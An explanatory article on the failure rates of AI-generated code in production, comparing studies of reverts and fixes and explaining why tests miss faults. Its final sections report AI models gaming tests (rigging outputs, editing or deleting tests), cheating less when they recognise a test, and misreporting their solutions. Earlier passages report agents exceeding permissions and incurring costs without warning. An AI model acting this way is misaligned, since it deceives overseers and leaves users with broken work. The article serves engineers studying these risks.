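# AI-generated code in production: why it fails after passing tests, and when a person must review it

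## How a change reaches production, and where AI tools come in

AI-generated code is code that a large language model writes, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. Until about 2025, programmers mostly asked these models for short snippets and pasted them into their own files. Newer tools edit whole files, run commands and work for hours on one task. At some of the largest software companies, they now write most of the new code.

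Some AI-generated code passes every test and a trial run, then fails once real people depend on it. It might refund the wrong amount, lock customers out or run up a bill. Human programmers make such mistakes too, but AI increases the amount of code to check and, in some setups, removes the person who used to check it. Whether a change may go live therefore depends a good deal on which checks it has been through and what each check can show.

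### One change, from request to rollback

A *change* is a set of edits that a team proposes, checks and releases as one unit. It may affect code, configuration (the settings that the code reads) or infrastructure (the servers and databases that the code runs on). For example, the managers of an online shop that refunds any item within 14 days may want to offer refunds within 30 days and store credit after that. This change would require editing perhaps a dozen lines of the shop's software.

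The change begins as a request, in which someone writes down the rule. This catches disagreements about what the shop wants, such as whether the 30 days run from the order or from delivery. A programmer who works through the rule while writing the code then soon finds cases the request left open, such as an order that a customer paid for half with a gift card.

Automated tests come next. These are small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare each result with the right answer. One test might check that an item that arrived 29 days ago gets money back, and another that an item that arrived 31 days ago gets credit. Tests catch wrong results in cases that somebody thought of, and old features that the new code has broken. They depend on a *test oracle*, the source of the right answers, which here is the managers' written rule. Teams often report *test coverage*, the share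 of lines or branches (alternative paths through the code) that run during the tests, but a line can run without any test checking what it produced. *Mutation testing* is a stricter measure, in which programmers plant small faults and count how many the tests detect. The two refund tests would miss a fault that changed "30 days or fewer" to "fewer than 30 days".

The programmer then opens a *pull request*, which submits the change for checking before it joins the team's shared code. The pull request shows the edits line by line against the old version, so people can spot unintended ones, such as a leftover change to the login page. A colleague then reviews the change and should catch problems that the tests don't check for, such as code that the next programmer will not understand or a conflict with the *operational context*. This context is the facts about the live system that its code does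 not state, including load, data, permissions, cost and unwritten rules. For example, the accounts department might export each day's refunds at midnight with an old program that cannot read store credit.

The size of a change does not reliably show how dangerous it is. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line edit that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication, the check on who is logging in. An AI reviewer flagged it in time, and the engineer said afterwards they would not have caught it alone.

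Accepting a pull request is called *merging*. Merging catches conflicts with other people's work, such as a colleague's edits to the same lines. The merged code then goes to *staging*, a copy of the system where the team tries the change before release. The copy is usually smaller and uses artificial data. Staging catches parts that work alone but fail together, such as refund code that sends amounts in euros to a payment service that takes them in cents.

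Release puts the change into *production*, the live system that real users and real data depend on. A cautious team starts with a *canary release*, sending a small share of traffic to the new version and comparing the results with the old one. This can expose faults that appear only with real customers, and it limits the *blast radius*, meaning how much of a system, and how many users, one faulty change can harm. Monitoring continues after that, with alarms on error counts, response times or total refunds per hour that should catch damage that shows only with time. If an alarm goes off, the team can order a *rollback*, which restores the previous version on the live system, and a *revert*, which removes the change from the shared code. A rollback only partly fixes what the earlier steps missed, because it does not recover money that the shop has already paid out.

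### How far the tool works alone

AI tools can enter this sequence at several points. A completion tool only suggests text, which the programmer accepts or ignores. A *coding agent* plans, edits files and runs commands over many steps, and how much of its work a person sees depends on how the team sets it up. The same product can often work in either way, so a manager can learn little about the risk from its name.

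| What the AI tool does | First person to see the result | What stands between the tool and users |
|---|---|---|
| Completes a line | The programmer, while typing | The programmer's own reading, tests, human review, staging, monitored release |
| Edits files while a developer watches | The developer, as the edits appear | The developer's reading, tests, human review, staging, monitored release |
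| Opens a pull request | The reviewer | Tests, human review, staging, monitored release |
| Opens a pull request that merges automatically | Possibly nobody before release | Tests, an AI reviewer if the team has one, staging, monitored release |
| Runs commands on the live system | Whoever approves the command, if the tool must ask | Limits on the tool's permissions, an approval prompt, monitoring |

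A developer who watches an agent edit files can read every edit, but might not. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) observe in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* that developers routinely accept plausible-looking code without fully understanding its later effects. The later review may be the first time anyone reads such code carefully.

Engineers have merged more code as AI tools have become more independent. At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the number of lines each engineer merged per day held steady from 2021 to 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy, and climbed faster in 2026, when the models could work unattended for longer. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person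 four years, and reading that many fixes also takes a long time.

As a result, pull requests pile up waiting for review. Engineers at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, wrote in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) that review is very good at catching bugs but is also "one of the most reliable ways to bottleneck an engineering team". In the talk *AI Works, Pull Requests Don’t*, Webster described huge AI-written pull requests that overwhelm reviewers. Anthropic says its own human reviewers have the same problem.

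Such a queue makes automatic merging attractive. A team can prevent it with a setting called branch protection, which blocks a merge until the change meets stated conditions. In its instructions for adding an AI reviewer to pull requests, Anthropic tells teams to require approval from a code owner, the person answerable for that part of the code. A team that drops this requirement lets changes merge after only the tests and perhaps an AI review. Anthropic went back over the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before production, which is useful but would have missed most of them.

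An agent that runs commands on the live system can skip the whole sequence. In *direct application*, the agent puts a change into effect without a person inspecting it first. Al Hasan and Biswas regard this shift from suggesting changes to executing them as the main source of the operational risks they study, because a model's mistake can alter code, configuration or infrastructure before anyone steps in. Direct application is attractive because it is fast. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company estimates that the work would normally take two to three days.

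Whether a coding agent can change production without review then depends mostly on its permissions, as a dispute at Amazon illustrates. Amazon employees told the *Financial Times* that Kiro, the company's coding agent, had caused an incident in December 2025 by pushing code to production. Amazon's cloud division denied this to The Stack, a technology news site. A spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". The company added that the incident affected a single service. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because an agent can do only what its permissions allow, and the engineer's role had made those too broad. Amazon afterwards required peer review for production access, which had been possible without it.

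### How much of the code AI writes

In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company did not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of edits. Anthropic also did not state how much of the code reaches production without a person changing it.

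Google said in April 2026 that 75% of its new code was AI-generated, up from 50% the previous autumn. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google described this code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", though it also said that its engineers were starting to direct groups of autonomous agents. The Stack reported that the chief financial officer of Google's parent company had earlier told investors that agents wrote about 50% of its code. That may be a narrower category, since it should exclude lines proposed by a completion tool, which "AI-generated" can include.

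Estimates of how much code AI writes differ most because of which code they count. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the lines the company merged to production, and 90% or more counting scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic's attribution method misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically. The gap was much wider in autumn 2025. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimated that AI then wrote around half of Anthropic's merged lines, but closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts that somebody ran once. Merged lines are the better measure for readers concerned with live systems, because a script that a researcher runs once and deletes never becomes part of one.

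Other companies use different measures. MobileSyrup (2026) reports that Meta set a goal for 55% of code changes in some of its divisions to be "Agent-Assisted" by the end of 2025. That label could cover anything from one corrected line to the entire change. For 2026, Meta expected 65% of the engineers in one division to write 75% of their code with AI. Meta's figures are targets, so they aren't comparable to Google's 75%, which is a measurement.

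Anthropic's filing also put the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 level. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) notes the company's warning that this measures the quantity of code and does not mean productivity rose equally. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eight times, but that described what a typical engineer merged, while the later figure is an average of what engineers contributed, so part of the jump may come from the change of measure. Redwood Research also points out that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of very low value, which is a reason to discount all such numbers as signs of progress. Quantity is still close to the right measure for the people who check the code, because they must deal with worthless lines as well as good ones.

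A company can have AI write nearly all its code while people still direct most of the tasks. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Anthropic estimates Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Far more of the work, about 90%, was "collaboration", in which Claude does large pieces under close human direction.

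### What counts as a failure

None of those shares measures how often AI-written code goes wrong. In the evidence on that question, "failure" can mean three different events: a reviewer rejects the pull request, someone has to revert or fix the change after it is merged, or the change harms users, as when the shop's customers get the wrong refund.

A code change can be rejected in review, reverted after merging, or harmful to customers without being all three. A reviewer can reject a correct refund rule because the managers have changed their minds. The team can merge the rule and revert it the same afternoon, before it affects any customer. A rule that underpays one customer in ten by a few cents can run for a year without anyone rejecting or repairing it. Rejections also depend on how strict the reviewers are, so a team that tightens its review may well see more rejections and less harm.

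Anthropic's figures show why it matters which stage is measured. According to Anthropic, its AI reviewer reported issues on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues each, and on 31% of those under 50 lines. Programmers could still act on these findings before merging, so the figures don't estimate how many large changes fail in production. Anthropic also measured an earlier stage, reporting that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks. A session counted as a success if a second copy of Claude judged the job clearly done without the user having to correct it. It can meet that standard before its code reaches a live system.

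Collections of incident reports offer the closest evidence of real harm, but they can't show how often agents fail, since people seldom file a report about a job that went well. Al Hasan and Biswas gathered 16,586 reports from the public issue pages of 13 AI coding models and tools, filtered them with three language models, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. They graded each failure from one, for a trivial matter of style, to five, for immediate, irreversible harm such as the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code. They rated 326 of the 547, about 60%, as high or critical in severity.

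The harm in such reports can also fall on the developer rather than their customers. In one, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. Without warning the developer, the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated existing services. The developer found out six months later, from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. No reviewer had rejected the setup, and nobody had repaired it in that time.

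## How often AI-written changes fail after release

To measure a failure rate, researchers have to follow every change, because incident reports cover only the failures. They also have to compare the AI-written changes with ones that people wrote for similar systems. Researchers published several such comparisons in 2026, one from inside Google and the others from open-source projects, whose code and history are public. In the main results, AI-written changes needed between slightly fewer repairs than human-written ones and about 1.6 times as many. Surveys of managers suggest a much worse record, but the companies behind them asked a different question.

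### Google's C++ code

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3.52 million changes that Google's engineers merged between April 2025 and April 2026. Google's editing tools logged the origin of each piece of text as it appeared, so the researchers did not have to guess afterwards which code came from a model. Over the year, the AI share of new code in the main programming languages rose from 29% to 69%. The paper compares quality only for C++, which companies use where software must run fast.

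Before merging, AI-written changes failed to build (compile into a working program) about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones. Reviewers opened 1.92 times as many blocking threads (comments that the programmer must resolve before the change can merge) on AI-written changes, which also took 19% longer to get through. Tran and colleagues describe these ratios as unadjusted, and size may explain some of the difference, because reviewers usually find more to object to in a longer change. The median AI-written change touched 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human-written one.

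AI-written changes had more build failures and blocking comments before merging, but engineers later reverted them only about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. Tran and colleagues reasonably conclude that Google's reviewers and automated checks catch the fatal errors before or during release. But every change in this comparison had already passed those checks, so the figure doesn't show how AI-written code would fare without them. The earlier build failures and blocking comments suggest it would fare worse. A company that dropped review because of the 0.9 figure might well remove one of the safeguards that kept reverts low.

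The revert figure has other limits. It combines short completions with the work of agents, and models from the start of the year with much stronger ones from the end. It is also a ratio, so an outsider can't use it to work out what share of Google's changes engineers revert. It also excludes faulty changes that engineers repair with a second change instead of undoing.

Some faults never lead to a revert because nothing visibly breaks. Tran and colleagues matched about 6,000 functions (named blocks of code) written mostly by AI with about as many written mostly by people, and tracked each group's share of the application's computing power in production. By early 2026 the AI-written group's share had grown to 1.31 times its starting level and the human-written group's to 1.25 times, a difference of about 5%. For memory the levels were 1.36 and 1.25, a gap the researchers put at about 8%.

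This is probably because AI tools wrote their own loops about twice as often as people did, made fewer calls to shared library functions that specialists have already tuned, and more often copied data that the program could have passed along without copying. A function like this gives the right answer, so it passes its tests and nobody complains, but the company pays for the extra machines. At Google's scale, 5% is a great deal of money, while the online shop with the new refund rule would probably never notice. The researchers also reduced warnings about such inefficiencies by 11% by telling a model which ones to avoid while it rewrote 50 functions.

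### Fixes, reverts and rewritten lines in open source

Open-source histories record when a change was merged but seldom when it reached users, so studies of them measure time from the merge. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) examined 6,774 pull requests that five coding agents had contributed to popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025, and looked for fixes in the 30 days after each merge. They considered later pull requests that were labeled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files. They judged a sample of these by hand to decide whether they repaired the earlier change, and had an AI model judge the rest. When they checked the model's work, about 90% of the repairs it had reported were real.

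Among agent merges with a full 30 days of history, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. To compare agents with people fairly, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues restricted both groups to the same months, in which 3.7% of agent merges and 2.3% of human merges needed a confirmed fix. Within the same project, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's merge. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true odds could be only slightly higher or more than double. Half of the fixes arrived within a week. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many separate edits before the merge had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

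More than 95% of the agents' merged changes needed no confirmed fix within a month, but they still did worse than human changes, which was not the case at Google. One possible reason is that the agents' changes got less review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 61% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. Google runs its changes through a central review system. The agents may also have done worse because they date from the first half of 2025, and current ones are far more capable.

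Revert rates vary more among AI agents than between agents and people. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days. Of those written by people, 11.5% were reverted, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 10.5% for Claude Code, 11.4% for Cursor, 12.5% for GitHub Copilot and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. Only the rates for Codex and Devin differed from the human rate by more than chance would explain.

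These revert rates are rough. Kraishan searched the later history of each pull request's most-edited file for messages that mention a revert, so a revert of someone else's work in the same busy file could be counted against that pull request. This may be why the human revert rate here is about five times the human fix rate that Takerngsaksiri's team measured. The longer period alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the fixes arrived early. Codex's low rate needs particular caution, because at least 8,000 of its roughly 17,800 pull requests came from projects outside the human sample, and those projects may revert less.

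Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, recording when and why later changes altered or deleted them. Lines written by AI agents and by people changed at similar rates overall, but agents' lines needed corrective work, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. A security scanner also flagged possible serious weaknesses 1.51 times as often per line in agents' code as in people's.

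The same study has the most direct evidence on merging without review, which was far more common in some of its 182 projects than in others. Each additional 10 percentage points of a project's pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more upkeep for agent-written lines relative to human-written ones. This is limited support for review because upkeep includes every later edit, even to add new features, and the six project traits that Xia and Miller examined explain only 6% of the variation between projects in total. Teams that skip review may also be careless in other ways. The result is consistent with Google's, but neither group of researchers tested what happens when a team stops reviewing.

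### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | What it counted | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Reverts of merged C++ changes at Google | About 0.9 times the human rate | No rate given |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merges with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Kraishan | Merges with a revert message on the most-edited file within 90 days | 6.1% to 14.5%, depending on the agent | 11.5% |
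| Xia and Miller | Lines that a bug fix changed within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |

Averaging these results makes no sense because each row counts a different event. Even researchers who count the same event can reach opposite conclusions, depending on how they weight it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) gives an invented example of a project with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches again. The human code looks short-lived when counted by lines, because 91% of them changed, even though only 1% of the pull requests did. In the paper's real data, from 215 open-source projects, agents' code lasted longer than human code when each pull request had equal weight, but there was no significant difference when each line had equal weight.

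In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), the same researchers, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, tested how much such choices can change a result. They ran 88 versions of the comparison of agent and human code, varying how they tracked lines, what they counted as a modification and which projects they compared. They separated Devin, which teams give whole tasks, from four agents that developers supervise more closely. For the supervised agents, mostly Copilot, the code was modified sooner than human code in only 1 of 44 versions.

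Whether Devin's code appears to be modified sooner than human code depends on the statistical method. In 22 versions of the analysis, the researchers compared code across different projects. When they treated every line as independent evidence, Devin's code was modified sooner in 15 versions. When they allowed for the fact that lines in one project tend to change together, this was true in only 3, about as many as chance would produce. The second approach is sounder because one clean-up can alter thousands of lines but is still a single event. One pull request also contained 42% of Devin's lines, so what happened to it could change any result based on counting lines.

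Working out why a line changed is harder still. Researchers often search for keywords in the messages that describe code changes, which can give badly wrong results. In the earlier study by Rahman and colleagues, a search for "auth", meant to find work on authentication, could also match "Co-authored-by", the label agents use to sign their changes. This made agents' code appear to need far more preventive work than it did.

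The problem affects the 49% figure for corrective work. Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and sorted the modifications in two ways. Agents' lines needed corrections at 0.68 times the human rate when the sorting used keywords first, and at 1.37 times the human rate when a language model did the sorting. Chance could explain either result. After they corrected for the models' sorting mistakes, about one in four later modifications fixed a defect, in both agents' and people's code.

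These results make the 49% figure less convincing but don't disprove it. Xia and Miller compared their sorting of 100 changes with a person's and found close agreement, much closer than the keyword rules in the other study achieved. Their data also run to May 2026, while the pull requests in the other study end in August 2025. The combined evidence is consistent with AI-written code needing modestly more repair than human code where checks are light, and little or no more where they are strong. It does not support the claim that merged AI-written code fails several times as often as human code. The size of the difference at a given company probably depends on the agent, the project and the checks.

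The studies report different figures for who repairs agents' code, but they counted different edits over different periods. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only fixes made within 30 days and found that the agent that wrote a faulty change also submitted 70% of the confirmed fixes. Rahman and colleagues counted every later edit over at least five months and found that people made 88% of the modifications to agents' code. In the 182 projects, people carried out more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. A manager who expects agents to fix their own faulty changes should still set aside some of the engineers' time.

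### What managers report

Surveys report much higher rates. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) surveyed 200 leaders of operations teams at large companies, all directors or above. It reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production after passing quality checks and staging, and that 88% of organizations need two or three attempts to release one AI-generated change. Lightrun sells tools for debugging live systems. Its 43% is nearly ten times the rate of confirmed fixes in open source, but the two aren't comparable, because an engineer may debug code in production and find that the fault lies elsewhere. The survey also relies on the impressions of senior managers, who seldom do the debugging, while the open-source researchers counted changes.

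In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), most of the technology leaders surveyed rated AI-generated code above human code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents once it shipped. If they are right, approval at review is a poor predictor of incidents after release. But the survey result doesn't show how large the increase was, and a company that releases more changes should expect more incidents even if each change is as safe as before. In the same survey, 62% said their teams confidently ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line, which could also increase incidents. New Relic sells monitoring software, which 96% of the leaders called imperative.

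In July and August 2026, Undo, another company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, mission-critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organization had, in the previous six months, had a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools. This figure depends on the leaders' memories and on their judgment of whether AI played a part, which is often a matter of opinion.

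Even if every one of them judged correctly, the 81% would be consistent with a very low failure rate. If a company releases 300 AI-written changes a month and one in a thousand causes an incident, the chance of at least one incident in six months is about 83%. Large companies release many more changes than that, so nearly all of them will have had an incident even if failures are rare. Undo's other results are more informative about how AI affects development time. Some 79% of the leaders said that their releases come no faster than before AI, and they estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 writing code.

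DORA, a long-running Google research programme on how well organizations deliver software, surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025 for Google's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025). Of these, 95% relied on AI at work. Heavier AI use was associated with faster delivery and, as RedMonk noted, higher code quality, but also with more instability, DORA's term for releases that need immediate repair and unplanned releases that follow an incident. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has little commercial reason to publish bad news about them. The survey found correlations between people's answers, so it can't show that AI caused the instability.

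In its summary of DORA's findings, Google Cloud (2025) argues that AI speeds up development and exposes weaknesses later in the process. Without strong automated tests and quick feedback, it says, a larger volume of changes leads to instability. This explanation would hold even if AI-written changes were no worse than human ones. A DORA report of May 2026 on the financial return from AI seems to make a similar point. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that AI without good engineering "just scales your problems".

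Newer data that don't rely on people's memories are more encouraging. CircleCI, which sells build and test services, analysed more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that the success rate of runs on teams' shared code had recovered from a five-year low, and that teams were fixing broken versions sooner. A failed run often stops a fault before it reaches users, so these figures don't measure outages. But the recovery suggests that some teams have learned to handle the extra code, and that results from 2025 may be too pessimistic for those teams.

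### Three times as many changes

The number of failures a team faces is the number of changes it releases multiplied by the share that fail. If a team releases 100 human-written changes a month and 2.8% need a fix, it has about 3 fixes to make each month. The 2.8% is an estimate, calculated by dividing the 4.5% of agent merges that needed a confirmed fix by the roughly 1.6-fold gap between agents and people. The human rate in the study itself was slightly lower.

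The team then switches to coding agents and releases 300 AI-written changes a month. At a fix rate of 4.5%, it now has 13 or 14 fixes to make. If the agents did better than people and only 2.5% of their changes needed a fix, the team would still have 7 or 8, more than twice as many as before. To get back to 3, it would need a fix rate below 1%, about a third of the human rate. Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's comparison, but this was still about half the human rate.

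According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), AI-assisted work more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merges each month. As a result, the company reviewed its quality and reliability controls and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. If the number of changes doubles, the failure rate has to halve to keep the number of failures the same.

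A company may decide that the extra failures are worth it. Three hundred changes might bring three times as many improvements, and a customer who gets a useful new feature may forgive a short fault. But the engineers who answer alarms at night have to handle every failure, however low the failure rate. If the number of engineers stays the same, faults begin to overlap and each one lasts longer. The calculation also treats all changes as alike, although a wrong refund does far more harm than a misaligned button.

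### What a team should record

A team can't infer its own failure rate from Google's or anyone else's, because agents, projects and checks differ too much. It can measure the rate by keeping a few records for each release. The first should show whether a person or an AI tool wrote most of the change, which tool it was, and whether anyone read the change before it went live. The team should note this during the work, as Google's tools do, because it is hard to reconstruct later. The same record should include the size of the change, so that the team doesn't compare long AI-written changes with short human ones.

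The team should then note whether anyone reverted, rolled back or fixed the change within 30 days, and link each repair to the change that made it necessary, so that it doesn't have to guess from keywords and shared files as the open-source studies did. For any failure that reached users, the team should also record how many people were affected and how long the service took to recover. Undo's report likewise treats defect rates and time to resolution as better measures of progress than lines of code. Each month's summary should include the number of failures as well as the rate, since the number can rise while the rate falls.

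Small teams need many months of data to compare fix rates. If a team makes 100 changes a month and its true fix rate is 2.8%, it could easily see anywhere from zero to six fixes in a month by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2.8% and 4.5%, a team needs about 1,900 AI-written changes and as many human-written ones. The team in the example would collect enough AI-written changes in a little over six months, but it would need 19 months of records from before the switch to have enough human-written ones. It therefore makes sense to start keeping records before giving agents more work, and to investigate each serious failure when it happens instead of waiting for the averages.

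## Why code that passes its tests can still be wrong

Every AI-written change that Google's engineers later reverted had passed the company's automated checks. A passing test shows only that one version of the code, given particular inputs in a particular setup, produced the results the test's writer expected. The code may still fail on other inputs, and the expected results may be wrong.

### Full coverage and a crash

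Suppose a company wants to know how quickly its servers answer. Every minute, each server sends a list of its recent response times in milliseconds, and a function works out the average. An AI tool writes the function and one test:

```python
def average_response_time(times):
    return sum(times) / len(times)

def test_average_response_time():
    assert average_response_time([100, 200, 300]) == 200
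```

The function adds up the times and divides by how many there are. The test gives it a list of three times and checks that the answer is 200. The test passes, and test coverage is 100% because the only line in the function's body ran.

Suppose a server gets no requests for a minute and sends an empty list. A function that divides by the length of the list will then divide by zero and crash. If the same program monitors all the company's servers, one idle server may stop the monitoring of all of them.

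Coverage didn't reveal the fault because it measures how much of the existing code ran, and the fault here is a missing line. Coverage is still useful for finding code that the tests never reach, but a high figure is weak evidence that the tests are good. If someone deleted the comparison with 200 from this test, coverage would stay at 100%, even though the test could then fail only if the function crashed.

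Even for lists that aren't empty, the test can pass code that is wrong. The average of 100, 200 and 300 is 200, but so are the median and the difference between the largest and smallest numbers. A function that returned either of these would pass, as would one that always returned 200. A single test with 100, 200 and 900 would catch all three errors, because the average is 400, the median is 200 and the difference is 800.

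Nobody can test every case in a larger program. The online shop's refund might depend on whether the item came back before, on or after the last day; whether the customer paid by card, gift card or both; whether there was a discount; and whether part of the order had already been returned. That makes 36 combinations for one small rule. Ten separate yes-or-no conditions would make 1,024.

### Where the right answer comes from

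To fix the crash, a programmer has to know what the function should return for an empty list. Returning zero would stop the crash but make the idle server look like the fastest in the company. A program that sends customers to the fastest server would then send them to this one, which would be a serious problem if the server is getting no requests because it is broken, rather than merely idle. Returning "no data" is probably safer, but the code alone can't show which choice is right, so somebody who knows what the average is for has to decide.

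The *oracle problem* is software researchers' term for the lack of a reliable way to tell whether a program's output is correct. When one model writes both the code and the tests, it usually bases the expected results on the same reading of the request as the code, so a misreading ends up in both.

For example, a shop's managers want to refund items returned within 30 days. A customer orders a coat on March 1, receives it on March 5 and returns it on April 2, which is 32 days after the order but 28 days after delivery. The managers meant 30 days from delivery, so the customer should get a refund. A model that counts from the order date writes code that gives store credit instead, then writes a test that expects store credit. The test passes, and a hundred more tests based on the same reading would also pass without revealing the error.

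Asking a different model to write the tests may help, but an ambiguous sentence can mislead both models in the same way. A human tester can misread it too, though one who works near the managers is more likely to ask what they meant. Unclear requests are a common problem for coding agents. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that, in the company's experience building the agent Devin, models struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints.

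A model that has to raise test coverage can easily take the expected results from the code itself, by running each function and writing a test that requires the same output. Engineers do this on purpose before they clean up old code, because such tests show whether the cleanup has changed what the code does. But they are no evidence that the code is correct. If a shop's code mistakenly charges tax on gift cards, the new test will require that tax. A programmer who later corrects the mistake will see the test fail and may well put the error back.

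### Fake services and hidden errors

Tests seldom contact the outside services that a program depends on. Paying a real refund on every test run would be expensive, so programmers replace the payment service with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. The mock reflects what its author assumed about the real service. If a model writes code that wrongly sends amounts in euros, it will probably also write a mock that accepts euros, and the test will show only that the code works with the mock. Staging can expose this error if it connects to a realistic version of the service, but it can still miss problems with load, data and configuration.

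A mock that always accepts the refund also leaves refusals untested. Programs usually signal such problems by raising an *exception*, which stops the program's normal course unless other code catches it. Catching an exception is right when the code can deal with the problem. But code can also catch the exception, write a line in a log that nobody reads, and tell the customer that the money is on its way. A test that checks only the message to the customer will pass.

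AI-written code may hide failures or weaken safeguards more often than human-written code. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) used an automatic scanner to look for such faults, such as a function that reports "ok" even though it failed to save the data. The scanner checked 955 files from coding agents' pull requests and 955 files by people, matched by programming language and size. It found 0.435 high-severity problems per AI-written file and 0.242 per human-written file, a ratio of 1.8. The agents' files did worse in all three languages examined. The largest gap on a single check was for suppressed exceptions, with 263 cases in the agents' files and 185 in people's. People's files did worse on one kind of fault, background tasks that run without supervision, with 96 cases against the agents' 80.

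Parris designed the checks and severity ratings after noticing the pattern in a group of systems built with AI, and the scanner can't tell whether a flagged line is harmless in its context. A few files can also distort the averages. In Parris's earlier pilot, one file supplied 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human-written TypeScript. That pilot found a smaller overall ratio of 1.32, with Python code about equal. It is reasonable to think that agents' code hides errors somewhat more often, but someone using independent checks needs to confirm the figure of 1.8.

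Parris suspects that training is the cause, because people who rate a model's code may score it lower for crashing than for returning a wrong result without an error. The comparison can't test this because it covers only finished files and did not vary how the models were trained. Parris proposes comparing models before and after training on human feedback, which would be a much better test.

Parris also asked an AI model to apply the same checks to three files. The scanner had reported 15 failed checks across two of the files, and the model passed all 15. Either the model overlooked hidden errors or the scanner objected to harmless code, and this small comparison can't show which. A team that asks a model to look for suppressed exceptions should at least test it first on a few planted ones.

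### Answers fitted to the tests

A coding agent can often read the tests and run them any number of times. It may then find a way to pass them without solving the problem, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*. In the averaging example, it could add a line that returns 200 whenever the input is 100, 200 and 300. It could also change the expected result in the test or delete the test.

One way to measure how often an agent cheats to pass tests is to give it coding problems that have no honest solution. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in the model's system card, the developer's report on its testing. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the impossible problems, and on 20.0% when the instructions told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, and on 37.5% when told not to. The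 models probably cheat less often in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists, but real projects do contain impossible tasks, such as passing a test that has a mistake in it.

The instruction not to cheat helped, but a team shouldn't rely on it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when told not to (31.6%) than with neutral instructions (24.0%).

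Newer models may cheat less, although the evidence is thin. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026), which is tentative research, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on a benchmark of tempting shortcuts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Almost all of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two of the benchmark's environments. In one environment, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. With the same sentence, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If this holds up, developers who test a model in ways it can recognize as tests will underestimate how often it cheats for customers.

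In some of these attempts, Fable 5.2 also gave a false account of its solution, stating numbers that differed from those in its code. At first, peralice believed the model and suspected that the grader had a bug. An agent's summary of its work, even a specific one, is therefore poor evidence that the work is right.

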